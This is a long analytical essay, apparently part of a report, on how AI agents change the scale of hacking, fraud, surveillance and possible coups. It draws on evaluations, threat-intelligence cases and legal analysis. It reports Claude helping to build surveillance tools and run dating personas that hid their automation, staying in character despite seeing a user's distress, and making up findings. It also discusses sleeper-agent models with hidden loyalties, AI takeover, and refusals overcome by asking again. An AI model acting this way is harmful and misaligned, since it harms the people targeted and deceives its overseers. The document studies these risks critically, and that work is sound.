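The two gains in computing were small partly because testers already allowed large budgets for those tasks, and the new limits were less than twice as high. In health, however, more than 600 times as many tokens brought almost no improvement. The gain in mathematics is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. In the hacking tests, all ten models were still improving on the narrow tasks when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

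One likely reason is that more attempts help only if the agent or the operator can recognise a successful one, and an agent can check some kinds of work but not others. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers to each question. On the academic questions, repeated attempts added 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, but only nine points when they did not. On the health questions, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

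An agent trying to break into a computer usually gets this feedback automatically, because it either gains access or doesn't. In AISI's hacking tests, the researchers also told the agent when it had finished the task. AISI suspects that gains are weaker where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable. This would include much harmful work outside computing, such as making a plan whose flaws appear only when somebody tries to carry it out. The health test is only indirect evidence for that, because it measured the quality of written answers.

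Defenders can buy computation too, but it may help them more in some jobs than in others. Kassianik and colleagues also had agents investigate the records of past attacks. Doubling the spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised one open-weight model's score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, though the same model had gained ten points on the hacking challenges. Careful choice of searches mattered more than the amount of reasoning. When defenders look for weaknesses in their own software, their task is closer to the attacker's, and larger budgets may help them as much as they help attackers.

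Most of these networks had nobody defending them, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. Size alone makes an attack somewhat harder. *RangeFactory* (2026) compared matched networks of different sizes and found that the largest ones reduced the agents' success by about ten percentage points and raised their running time by 71% to 84%. An active defender may matter more. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) used a second AI agent to defend a simulated company network. The attacking agent still reached its goal, but it needed about 12 hours instead of four and gained control of six of the 13 machines instead of 11.

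These were single runs, and in another run with no defender the attacker also took only six machines, so chance may explain part of the difference. The defender's quality also seemed to matter. When a weaker model defended the same network, the attack took less than five hours and reached 11 machines, almost as if there had been no defender.

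## Labour: agents in place of staff, and people hired for the rest

Large-scale wrongdoing has usually required many people. A coup needs soldiers to occupy the ministries, a campaign against dissidents needs clerks to keep files on them, and a telephone fraud needs people to answer the calls. Any of these people can refuse to help, reveal the plan or make a mistake. This *accomplice constraint* has long limited what a small group can do in secret. An operator with AI can loosen it by using agents instead of staff, or by splitting the remaining work into pieces so small that hired workers learn little about the plan.

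A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each of n accomplices has a chance r of giving the plan away within a year, and that they act independently. The chance that the secret survives the year is then

(1 − r)^n

If each accomplice has a 2% chance of giving the plan away, it has a 13% chance of staying secret with 100 accomplices and an 82% chance with ten. Replacing 90 of the 100 people with agents would therefore make the plan likely to stay secret. Telling people less has a similar effect. If 100 hired workers knew so little that each had only a 0.1% chance of giving the plan away, it would stay secret about 90% of the time.

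These numbers are invented, and the formula doesn't account for people influencing each other, though one arrest or resignation can lead others to talk. It also leaves out the possibility that people refuse to take part. An operator can often replace one person who refuses, but not a whole army or civil service.

### Seizing power without wide cooperation

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove even that obstacle and let a small group, or one person, take control of a country. In an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson says that even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Because all of them can refuse to cooperate, power is spread more widely than it looks. If machines could do their work, a ruler would no longer need their cooperation.

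The argument is about future systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It is also mostly about people who already have power. Davidson and his co-authors think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

A head of state could insist that military robots and government AI systems obey one person. Strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their force, because the ruler could replace the strikers with AI. The head of an AI company could have AI systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to later ones until some of them ran military equipment. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them.

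A small group could also keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan a coup or hack into robots the army already owns. It might not need to control many robots, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening.

When the group posted a summary on the web forum LessWrong, readers raised several objections. One asked why developers should ever build a model that simply obeys, since a model with some sense of what it is for could refuse to help with a coup, as a soldier might. Someone replied that this was plausible and suggested making obedient versions only for particular tests and then deleting them. Another reader warned that people might be unable to correct a powerful model that held firmly to the wrong values. A model's ability to refuse its operator restores part of the check that human staff provided,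 but it could also make the model harder to control.

Another objection was that a human takeover might be less bad than AI systems seizing power for themselves. If it were a tenth as bad and made an AI takeover less likely, preventing coups could do more harm than good. The reply was that a coup would probably make an AI takeover easier. The plotters would have to trust AI systems to do the work of many human accomplices, and they couldn't easily use people to supervise those systems because most people would oppose the plan.

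Some readers doubted the precautions. A leader who fears a coup might put allies in charge of AI companies, which would concentrate power further. Davidson and his co-authors concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards. They answer that no single person can remove certain ones, such as government oversight, and that leaders may never consider seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity.

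The argument is strongest as a warning about a future in which machines can do nearly all the work a government depends on. It is weaker for any period when people still run the power stations, repair the data centres and carry most of the weapons, because those people could refuse. The evidence from actual misuse so far concerns a narrower change, in which AI takes over desk work.

### Analysts and engineers

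In one case, Anthropic banned a group of accounts that it believes were working for an intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government and directed against religious communities. The targets ranged from senior Catholic cardinals across Asia to private citizens, and included the leadership of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist groups and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese state calls an "evil cult".

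One operator ran four streams of work at once. They gave Claude material in several languages and received Chinese-language files based on internal templates. Each file listed a person's activities connected with China, any scandals and anything the state could use as leverage. The operation also gathered birth dates, immigration dates, social media accounts and floor plans of religious buildings. It produced reports every day.

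This is the intelligence desk that shrank from several teams of analysts to a single office. Any of those analysts might have had a relative in one of these churches, or disliked the work enough to tell someone about it. Anthropic says the office now produces thousands of investigations a month. It is imprecise about the size of the operation, referring in different places to one operator, one office and a group of accounts. Anthropic also doesn't report how accurate the files were or what officials did with them. The case is good evidence that fewer people can now do more paperwork, but it provides little evidence of how many more people the state found or harmed.

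In Mali, a single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering on a national surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and match individuals with the national biometric register.

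Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses some of these records. The consultant designed the system to get round that rule and had Claude build a feature that compiles a file on any phone number without asking the user for legal authority. If a team of engineers had done the work, one of them might have objected or later told a journalist. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the ban could not shut down the system because it runs on the customer's own computers with its own AI models.

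The consultant still could not have done this alone. Software that monitors three national phone networks is useless without a connection to them, and a private person would have struggled to get one. The customer was part of the state, which presumably also provided the access. AI removed the need for a team of programmers, but people in the phone companies and the intelligence service probably still knew something was going on.

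Desk work has shrunk in other fields too. One Russian buyer, for example, automated most of a procurement clerk's job. But many organisations have added AI to the staff they already had. Anthropic describes an Iranian propaganda network that still used dozens of activists, and an Iranian opposition group whose AI-written material went through correctors, managers and an approval committee. Some organisations may want the extra output more than the secrecy of a smaller staff, or may have other work for their employees.

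A model can also refuse, as an employee can. Claude declined some of the most severe requests in these cases, including help with covert interrogation, but its refusals were inconsistent. It would not openly profile people for two Iranian surveillance units, but it often helped them with the software for doing so. It also refused a request from an operator linked to Chinese public security, but when the operator asked again, it produced a document that named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control".

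An employee who refuses a request remembers it and may warn colleagues, but a model that refuses usually keeps no memory of the request in its next conversation. Whether the model's refusal has lasting consequences depends on whether somebody at the company sees the record.

### The people behind a dating-app fraud

In a fraud that Anthropic found in April 2026, a China-based studio combined agents with hired workers. It had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps for users in the United States and to run many of the profiles on them. Over two weeks, at least 25,000 people talked with more than 4,700 invented personas. The apps were advertised as fully human.

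The studio gave users an allowance for matching and messaging, and made money by selling in-app coins that bought more. Claude's instructions were never to reveal that a persona was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. The software faked likes and profile visits, and tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a machine.

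Claude could not appear on a live video call or follow somebody from a real person's social media account, so the studio recruited people by invitation to do these things. It mixed their profiles with the invented ones, with about three AI personas to each real person. A user who grew suspicious might get a live call from a real person, which would make the rest of the app more believable. The studio paid these workers for each message, call and follow. A smaller model suggested three replies to each message, and the worker tapped one.

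The personas sent about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or roughly 94 for every person contacted. At one message a minute for eight hours a day, sending that many would take about 350 people working every day. Using agents instead probably saved the studio a great deal in wages, and it avoided involving hundreds of people who would have known exactly what they were doing.

The operation still needed many people. If the three-to-one ratio held across the whole network, there would have been more than 1,500 real profiles beside the 4,700 invented ones. This is only a rough guess, because the ratio describes what users saw in the app, not how many workers the studio hired. Anthropic doesn't say whether these workers thought they were working for an ordinary dating service or guessed the truth and kept quiet.

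Claude did not reliably refuse here either. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some in which a user described a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Most of the time there was little to notice because Claude, like a hired worker, handled only part of the fraud. Its instructions looked like those of an ordinary companionship app, and no single conversation showed how the studio made its money.

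### A marketplace where software hires people

The dating-app studio recruited its own workers, which takes time and exposes the recruiter. An online marketplace does much of the recruiting for the operator. RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise jobs for people to do. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February and sorted them by hand.

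Ninety-nine of the listings, or 32.7%, came through channels meant for software. A person can use those channels too, so this does not prove that AI agents wrote the listings, but the timing suggests that software did much of the posting. The busiest of these accounts posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, under three different names. The true share of listings from agents could also be higher, because an agent that used the ordinary website would have looked like a person. Workers had almost no way to tell whether a poster was an agent, since the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human.

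The researchers identified six kinds of abuse.

| Kind of job | Listings | Median pay per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Checking places, people or facts | 12 | $10 |
| Opening accounts for somebody else | 8 | $13 |
| Following or commenting on social media | 5 | $1 |
| Signing up to financial services for referral rewards | 5 | $4 |
| Standing in for another person at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Helping with a login check | 1 | $60 |

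The $25 median price that the study's summary gives for this work is for all the listings except two obvious jokes. Most of the abusive jobs paid less, as the table shows. The six kinds add up to 35 listings, but Mehta and Deshkumar count 51 abusive listings when they test ways of screening them. So about 12% or 17% of the listings were abusive, depending on which count is right.

Some of those judgments are debatable. One job was plainly deceptive, since the poster wanted an engineer to discreetly take on another person's professional identity in job interviews and daily team meetings. But the largest group includes photographing a glacier and calling a public library to check its opening hours. The researchers also counted a request to bring a cold soft drink to a man in Barcelona at a set time. They classed such jobs as a security concern because an operator could use the same method to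 find out when a building is empty or where a person is. That is a reasonable warning about what the marketplace makes possible, but it doesn't show that anybody had used it this way.

The study also overstates how many jobs people filled. It reports that workers filled or partly filled 295 of 303 listings, or 97.4%. But the 295 are individual places, and the listings offered 12,049 places in total, so about 2.4% were filled. A table elsewhere in the study gives a rate of 0.8%. Only 85 listings were marked as assigned, completed or partly filled, and 35 of the 37 marked as completed had no recorded worker.

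Some posters may have been getting work without paying for it. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that this is common, because a poster who collects the work at the application stage never has to hire anyone. If so, the fill rate understates how many jobs people did. The rate could also be low because the site had very little real business in its first weeks.

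At least 100 people applied for every filled place, by either of the study's two totals for applications (about 30,000 and about 51,000). The login job attracted 79 applications and one of the account-opening jobs attracted 87. Applicants may not have understood these jobs, and might have backed out later. Still, nobody could count on a shortage of applicants to deter this kind of hiring.

Hiring people online for abuse predates AI agents. The study cites earlier research on Freelancer.com, an ordinary marketplace for freelance work, in which about 30% of jobs involved abuse such as opening accounts or manipulating social media. RentAHuman also lets software do the recruiting. Its physical reach was still modest, since people could do more than nine in ten of its jobs remotely. The study looked at the site when it was only two weeks old, and 57% of the listings dated from launch week, when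 curious people were trying it out.

### Workers who do not know the purpose

A person who phones a library for an unknown client has probably committed no crime, even if the client plans to burgle it. English law generally requires a guilty mind as well as a harmful act. When somebody uses an unwitting person to commit a crime, the courts treat the unwitting person as an *innocent agent* and the planner as the one who committed the crime. In a sixteenth-century case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know it was poisoned and gave it to their child, who died, and the court convicted Saunders of murder.

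*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes how an AI agent can organise a crime by dividing the plan into ordinary errands and hiring a different person for each. The workers may be innocent because they don't know the plan, and the agent can't be guilty because the law does not regard it as a person. Krook calls the result a responsibility gap, meaning that a crime has taken place but the law holds nobody responsible.

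The gap is real when an agent commits a crime that its user never wanted, but it is much smaller in deliberate misuse. Krook himself calls that case straightforward, because an operator who intends a crime and directs an agent to carry it out is guilty under existing law. The operator's messages to the agent may also serve as evidence.

His overall count makes the liability gap look wider than it is. He considers four parties (user, agent, developer and worker) in five scenarios. Of the 20 outcomes, only one leads to clear criminal liability, ten depend on what somebody knew or intended, and nine lead to no liability. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* repeats these figures. But five of the nine concern the AI agent, which nobody expects a court to convict. Most of the others involve an agent that exceeded its instructions or a user who can't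 be identified. An unidentified user may well be guilty, and the difficulty is finding them.

Legal problems remain even when the operator's intent is clear. Krook says that prosecutors could charge the operator with conspiracy, but conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people, and an operator who uses only agents and unwitting workers has not made one. That could matter because a conspiracy charge lets prosecutors act before the planned crime takes place, though they may have other charges available.

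An agent may also go further than the operator asked. Krook would hold the operator responsible for a further crime that the operator had foreseen as possible. That test comes from a 1985 case, but the UK Supreme Court rejected it in *R v Jogee* in 2016. Foresight is now only evidence of intent, so an operator may have a better defence than Krook suggests.

A worker is guilty of helping with a crime only if they know the essential facts that make it one, although deliberately avoiding the truth can sometimes count as knowledge. The caller to the library would not be guilty. Somebody who attends job interviews under another person's name knows that the employer is being deceived, whatever the client's larger plan may be. The police may still investigate workers who know nothing. If the operator has hidden well, a worker may be the only person the police can find, and Krook expects this to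 create pressure to hold somebody responsible.

### What new laws could add

Krook proposes *strict liability* for users and workers where the risks of AI agents are common knowledge, meaning a court could convict them without proof of intent or carelessness. This would help against a deliberate operator mainly when prosecutors could not prove the operator's intent. It seems a poor idea for workers, because it would punish the people who know least about the plan. Fear of prosecution can make workers ask questions, but no reasonable question will reveal an errand's purpose if the client lies.

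His suggestion that courts might come to expect reasonable care from workers is more promising. If an agent asks a worker to accept a very large money transfer, for example, the worker should find out more before agreeing. An honest person could comply with a duty like this because it depends on warning signs that the worker can see.

Krook also considers a new offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards, which could let the police act before an operator had harmed anyone. He recognises that it would need an exception for researchers who test safeguards to improve them. The offence would not cover an operator who used a model without safeguards, or one whose requests all looked harmless enough for the model to accept.

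He suggests strict liability for developers whose systems create risks to society as a whole, similar to the rules for companies that handle dangerous chemicals. A developer may see a whole series of requests where each worker sees only one errand, so it is often better placed to notice a plan. But the comparison with chemicals is imperfect because nobody has yet built safeguards that determined users cannot get past, so a careful company could be convicted along with a negligent one. He rejects prosecuting AI systems themselves, since a user could open a new account and start again.

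Strangely, these proposals leave out the marketplace. It has a record of every job a client has posted and which workers took it, and it can remove a listing before anyone does the work.

### How platforms and workers can stop such jobs

Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules for finding suspicious listings, most of them based on telltale wording. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings (17.2%). By the researchers' own labels, 51 of these were abusive and one was harmless. The site did not seem to screen listings this way. One listing that asked for 100 accounts with shared passwords stayed up for its full term.

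The rules would almost certainly do worse in practice. The researchers wrote them after labelling the listings, then tested them on the same listings. They also added two listings to the abusive group after the rules had flagged them, which made the rules look slightly better. A fair test would use listings the researchers had not seen. Posters would also change their wording once they noticed that the site was removing certain jobs. Still, the results show that much of the early abuse was crude enough for a very simple filter to catch.

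A platform could also limit how quickly one account posts jobs. This would have slowed the account that posted every 28 seconds, but an operator with cheap accounts could spread the jobs among them. The study also suggests requiring human approval for risky listings. This would restrain an agent that had gone beyond its instructions, but it would not stop deliberate misuse if the operator were the one approving, so the reviewer would have to work for the platform.

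Reviewers would do better to look at all of a client's jobs together. Help Net Security points out that neither a contractor photographing a building nor a courier collecting a package from a storage unit triggers an alert. Reviewers might have reason to question a client who orders both. An operator can avoid this check by spreading the jobs across several platforms, unless the platforms share information.

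Mehta and Deshkumar also propose that the site tell workers whether software posted a listing, and warn them about types of job that often involve abuse. The label would inform workers, but it would not identify malicious clients, who can post by hand. The request for an engineer with a borrowed identity came through the ordinary website, so a warning about that type of job would have been more useful than the label. The researchers also want a rule that clients must pay or formally reject applicants before closing a job, which would make it harder to collect free work.

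Workers can protect themselves, and sometimes the eventual victim, by asking who the client is and what the work is for before they start. They have good reason to turn down jobs that involve opening accounts for a stranger, impersonating someone or keeping the work secret. Saving the listing and messages gives workers some proof of what the client said and investigators a way to trace the client.

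Turning down a job may not stop it when dozens of other people have applied. Reporting it lets the platform remove the listing and check what else the client has asked for.

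## Digital access: accounts, networks and stolen credentials

A stolen login can expand an operation much faster than adding hired workers or agents a few at a time, because it may open systems that many people and companies share. A *credential* is anything that proves a user's right to enter a system, such as a password, an API key or a digital pass that keeps somebody logged in.

In June 2026 an extortionist or group calling itself Icarus used a single credential to enter the systems of Klue, a supplier of business software. According to the *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, Klue held digital passes that connected its product to customers' accounts with other services, including messaging, file storage and customer databases. Icarus used these passes to copy customers' data in bulk.

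Connections like these raise the loss from one success (L in the formula for expected harm), as they did long before AI. Agents mainly change the work that follows a break-in. An intruder in an unfamiliar network has to find out what each machine does, which credentials work where and which files someone would pay for. That takes a person a long time, and an agent can do it in several networks at once.

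Software flaws have overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way breaches begin. They now account for 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, according to figures from the telecoms company Verizon quoted in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Attackers who get in without credentials usually still need them to reach further systems.

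### Extortion and espionage in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude's coding agent to steal data and demand money to keep it private. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal ran a broad automated search and targeted whichever organisations it showed to be vulnerable.

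Claude helped with the break-ins, then picked out budgets, salaries and donor lists from the stolen files. It estimated how much each victim might pay and wrote a demand that quoted the victim's figures. It also drew up "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling the data or blackmailing individuals named in it. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Seventeen demands of between $75,000 and $500,000 would total between about $1.3 million and $8.5 million, but Anthropic reports only what the criminal asked for, not what anyone paid.

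Getting hired is a slower way to obtain a login. The same report describes North Korean workers who used Claude to win and keep remote engineering jobs at technology companies under false pretences. They seemed unable to do basic technical work or write a professional message without it. Anthropic presents this mainly as a way to earn wages for the country's weapons programmes, but such a job also comes with a legitimate account inside the employer's systems.

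A more automated case followed in November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to target about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work of exploring networks, breaking in and collecting data. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and deciding what to keep.

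Claude also often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The group therefore had to check all of its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The estimate of 80% to 90% rests on what Anthropic could see, which was the use of Claude. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says the hardest part was building the software that gave Claude its tasks, which people did. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. So Claude helped the group a lot, but the group already had skilled engineers.

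Critics said they could not check even this much. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other organisations look for the same attackers, and said existing defences could already detect the techniques. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, gave the company credit for disclosing the attacks but wrote on LinkedIn that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done as well. Klein answered that Anthropic had shared the traces privately with other companies and research labs.

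In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Toby Murray (2025) found the claims unsurprising, since much of hacking resembles the programming that Claude does every day. He suggested that Claude's invented results might explain why the group succeeded against so few of its targets. It was also unclear why Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model, where somebody was likely to notice. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at the technology company Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. That is speculation, and the group may simply have wanted the best model available.

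### A breach that outsiders could examine

In the next large case, between December 2025 and February 2026, somebody broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The security company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the operation, so investigators could study it without relying on an AI company. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports that Gambit counted 1,088 instructions to the AI, which led to 5,317 commands, or about five per instruction. Claude ran roughly 75% of the commands sent to government computers. Anthropic's estimate for the Chinese campaign was somewhat higher, but it measured the share of "tactical work" rather than commands.

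Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that the attackers took 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the larger figure presumably includes duplicates, companies or people who have died. It is also unclear how many people were behind the breach, since Hackread describes a lone hacker and Live Science a small group.

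One of the victims was a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, examined more than 350 of the recovered files for *AI in the Breach*, most of them AI-written programs. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems and no real knowledge of them. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server connected to the industrial side, identified what it was, rated it a valuable target and tried to log in. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the systems that control the water equipment.

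Dragos concluded that AI had added no new techniques but had made familiar ones much faster. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for use inside the victims' networks and kept correcting it as the work went on. Another program went from basic to professional in two days. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial systems and recommends more of it, so it has a reason to stress the danger. That makes its more modest findings, the failed login and the lack of new techniques, easier to believe.

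### Three operators in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report, the source of many of the cases above, describes very different operators who worked in similar ways. A lone hacktivist attacked political organisations in Europe. Several criminals, whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the extortion collective ShinyHunters, stole data to sell or hold to ransom. A Russian espionage team targeted governments and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

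| | Lone hacktivist | Extortion group | Espionage team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Exposing people linked to a political movement | Ransom and resale | Military and diplomatic intelligence |
| Targets | 42 tracked | Whoever had a weakness | More than 20 organisations |
| Access | At least 14 organisations | About 200 customers through one supplier | Email from at least eight organisations, among other systems |
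| Some of what they took | Donor and member records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages | Login passes from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours | Drone technology, more than 300,000 national identity records |

The hacktivist got into a third of the targets. At that rate, breaking into 200 organisations separately would have taken about 600 attempts. The extortion group reached its 200 victims by breaking into one software supplier. Another criminal in the same collective used a different supplier to take data from thousands of that supplier's customers. In a separate case, an attacker used one developer's stolen credential to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

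The espionage team has the lowest counts of organisations in the table, but a state can value a few mailboxes more than millions of card numbers. The team copied the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built and who supplied its parts. Its number of targets is rather uncertain because it depends on whether a scan counts as targeting. Anthropic counts more than 20 organisations in all, but says the team scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government bodies alone.

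The hacktivist's access mattered most because it let one person, using Claude, build a site where visitors could search by name for people connected with the political movement. The site combined stolen party records with tens of millions of entries from older leaks, including health and court data. Before AI, building a site like this would probably have taken a small team of programmers.

Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer infer much about who is behind an attack from its sophistication. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group that searched for new software flaws were undergraduates, which supports this conclusion. AI evidently let the students attempt what once took a professional team. The group pursued about 50 organisations, but Anthropic describes successful access to only three.

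### Why thieves want AI keys

An operator with a stolen AI key can sell it or use it. Brokers buy stolen keys and pass many of them to sellers of cheap AI access, who use each key until it runs out. An operator who keeps the key can run agents at the owner's expense, and the AI company may mistake the activity for that of an established customer.

The extortion group switched to its victims' keys whenever it found them. One key lasted about three weeks, and the group used it in attacks on other organisations, including a French retail chain. A typical successful run against the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network cost $168, so even $5,000 of unnoticed use on a stolen key would pay for about 30 runs at that price.

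In the model of scale and cost, a stolen key lowers the running cost c and probably also h, the chance that the company notices each attempt. It can also lower the replacement cost, because a break-in carried out with the key may turn up the next one. The operation then needs little money of its own to continue. It is still vulnerable to the key's owner, who may set a spending limit, notice a strange bill or cancel the key.

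Recent cases suggest that this has become common enough to finance whole campaigns. *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a ten-day operation that collected about 5,000 logins a day and was mostly funded by its victims. *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the AI company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent seeking credentials to its cloud computing account, and that related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies.

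A stolen key, however, gives access only to the models its owner may use. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal already had other companies' working keys to existing models and tried more than a dozen ways to reach the new one, but Anthropic says every attempt failed. Restricting a dangerous model to a few customers leaves thieves with far fewer useful keys to steal.

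### Evidence from 832 banned accounts

Striking cases provide little evidence of what most malicious customers do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines a much larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

Most of the users wanted help with preparation. Claude helped 560 of them (67%) with malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. The agents that ran whole intrusions in the famous cases were therefore unusual, at least until March 2026.

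Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding together how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed and how much harm the activity did or could do. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The researchers see users moving from writing tools in advance to asking for help during live attacks.

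That may well be right, but the score can't show that attacks became more successful. It is a sum of several parts, so an account can score highly without having any victims. The researchers acknowledge this, and accept that better detection may explain some of the rise. The requests also changed less than the scores did. The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, while work on new attack tools fell by 12% and searches for user accounts on a victim's systems rose by about 9%.

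The 54 users who moved through networks had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. Part of that gap probably comes from the scoring, which gives more points to work that could do more harm. Among the people Anthropic caught, technical ability was a poor guide to how worrying their use of AI was. Its correlation with the rest of their score was only 0.28, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation.

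The sample may miss both beginners and the most capable attackers. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably excludes many beginners who asked a few vague questions and gave up. Mishcon de Reya points out that the most capable attackers may avoid Anthropic's monitoring by using other companies' models or open-weight ones.

### What people still did, and why autonomy is not severity

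In the September 2026 cases, people still chose whom to attack, reviewed the results and worked out how to turn access into money. An agent can't tell from a network whether its operator cares about drones, a political party or ransom. People also had to review the results because an operator who threatens to publish worthless files is unlikely to be paid.

Agents had started to influence the choice of targets and the plans for making money, even if people took the final decisions. Claude chose targets inside the Mexican water utility's network, though a person had presumably chosen the utility. In the 2025 extortion campaign, Claude recommended what to demand.

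Turning stolen data into money was still the hardest part to automate. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes one operator who used agents for more than 100 attacks, broke into 27 organisations and stole more than 600,000 card records. Each record has value only while the card works and a buyer can be found. The Russian-speaking criminal's earlier haul of 26 gigabytes had an asking price of $1.5 million to $2.5 million, but that doesn't prove anyone bought it.

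Some attackers may be turning access into money more directly. *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a warning from India's cybersecurity agency about attacks that exploit trusted business processes to make companies send payments. Thieves who do this don't need to sell data or negotiate a ransom, but they still have to get the money out before a bank stops or reverses the payment.

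*Autonomy* is the share of the work that an agent does without a person, and *severity* is how much damage results. Anthropic measures them separately because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it found. Autonomy mainly makes each attempt cheaper and faster, which increases N, the number of attempts. Severity depends much more on what the attacker can reach with the access, and therefore on L.

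The cases support this. IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026) reports that, according to Google's threat researchers, an attack collected thousands of logins in under six hours. If most of the owners changed their passwords the next day, the damage could be small. By contrast, people on the Russian espionage team made each targeting decision themselves, and the team obtained military technology and more than 300,000 national identity records.

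Automation and severity are still connected over many attacks. If an operator can afford ten times as many attempts, the chance that one of them reaches a vital system goes up, even when the average break-in is minor. Hospitals and power companies therefore have reason to worry about cheap autonomous attacks, but how much of an intrusion a machine carried out is a poor guide to how urgent it is.

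### How far the company accounts can be trusted

AI companies have mixed motives when they publish these cases. A report about dangerous hackers can make a company look vigilant and its product powerful, and it may help the company in arguments over regulation. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and an advocate of open models, who accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to scare people into regulating open models out of existence.

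The reports also contain much that Anthropic had little reason to invent. They describe Claude helping criminals for weeks, making up stolen credentials and failing to refuse. Such admissions deserve more trust than statements that protect the company, such as Anthropic's assurance that thieves took keys only from its customers and never got into its own systems. Outsiders can't easily check that assurance.

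Checking Anthropic's claims has become somewhat easier since the 2025 espionage case. The September 2026 report includes technical traces for several operations, so other defenders can search their own records for them. Microsoft had also described in July a method the Russian team used against hotel guests, so a second company had seen part of the same activity. News coverage adds little for its volume. For example, CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarises the company's cases without testing them. An earlier CyberScoop article said the Chinese group had breached at least 30 organisations, although Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and a handful of successes.

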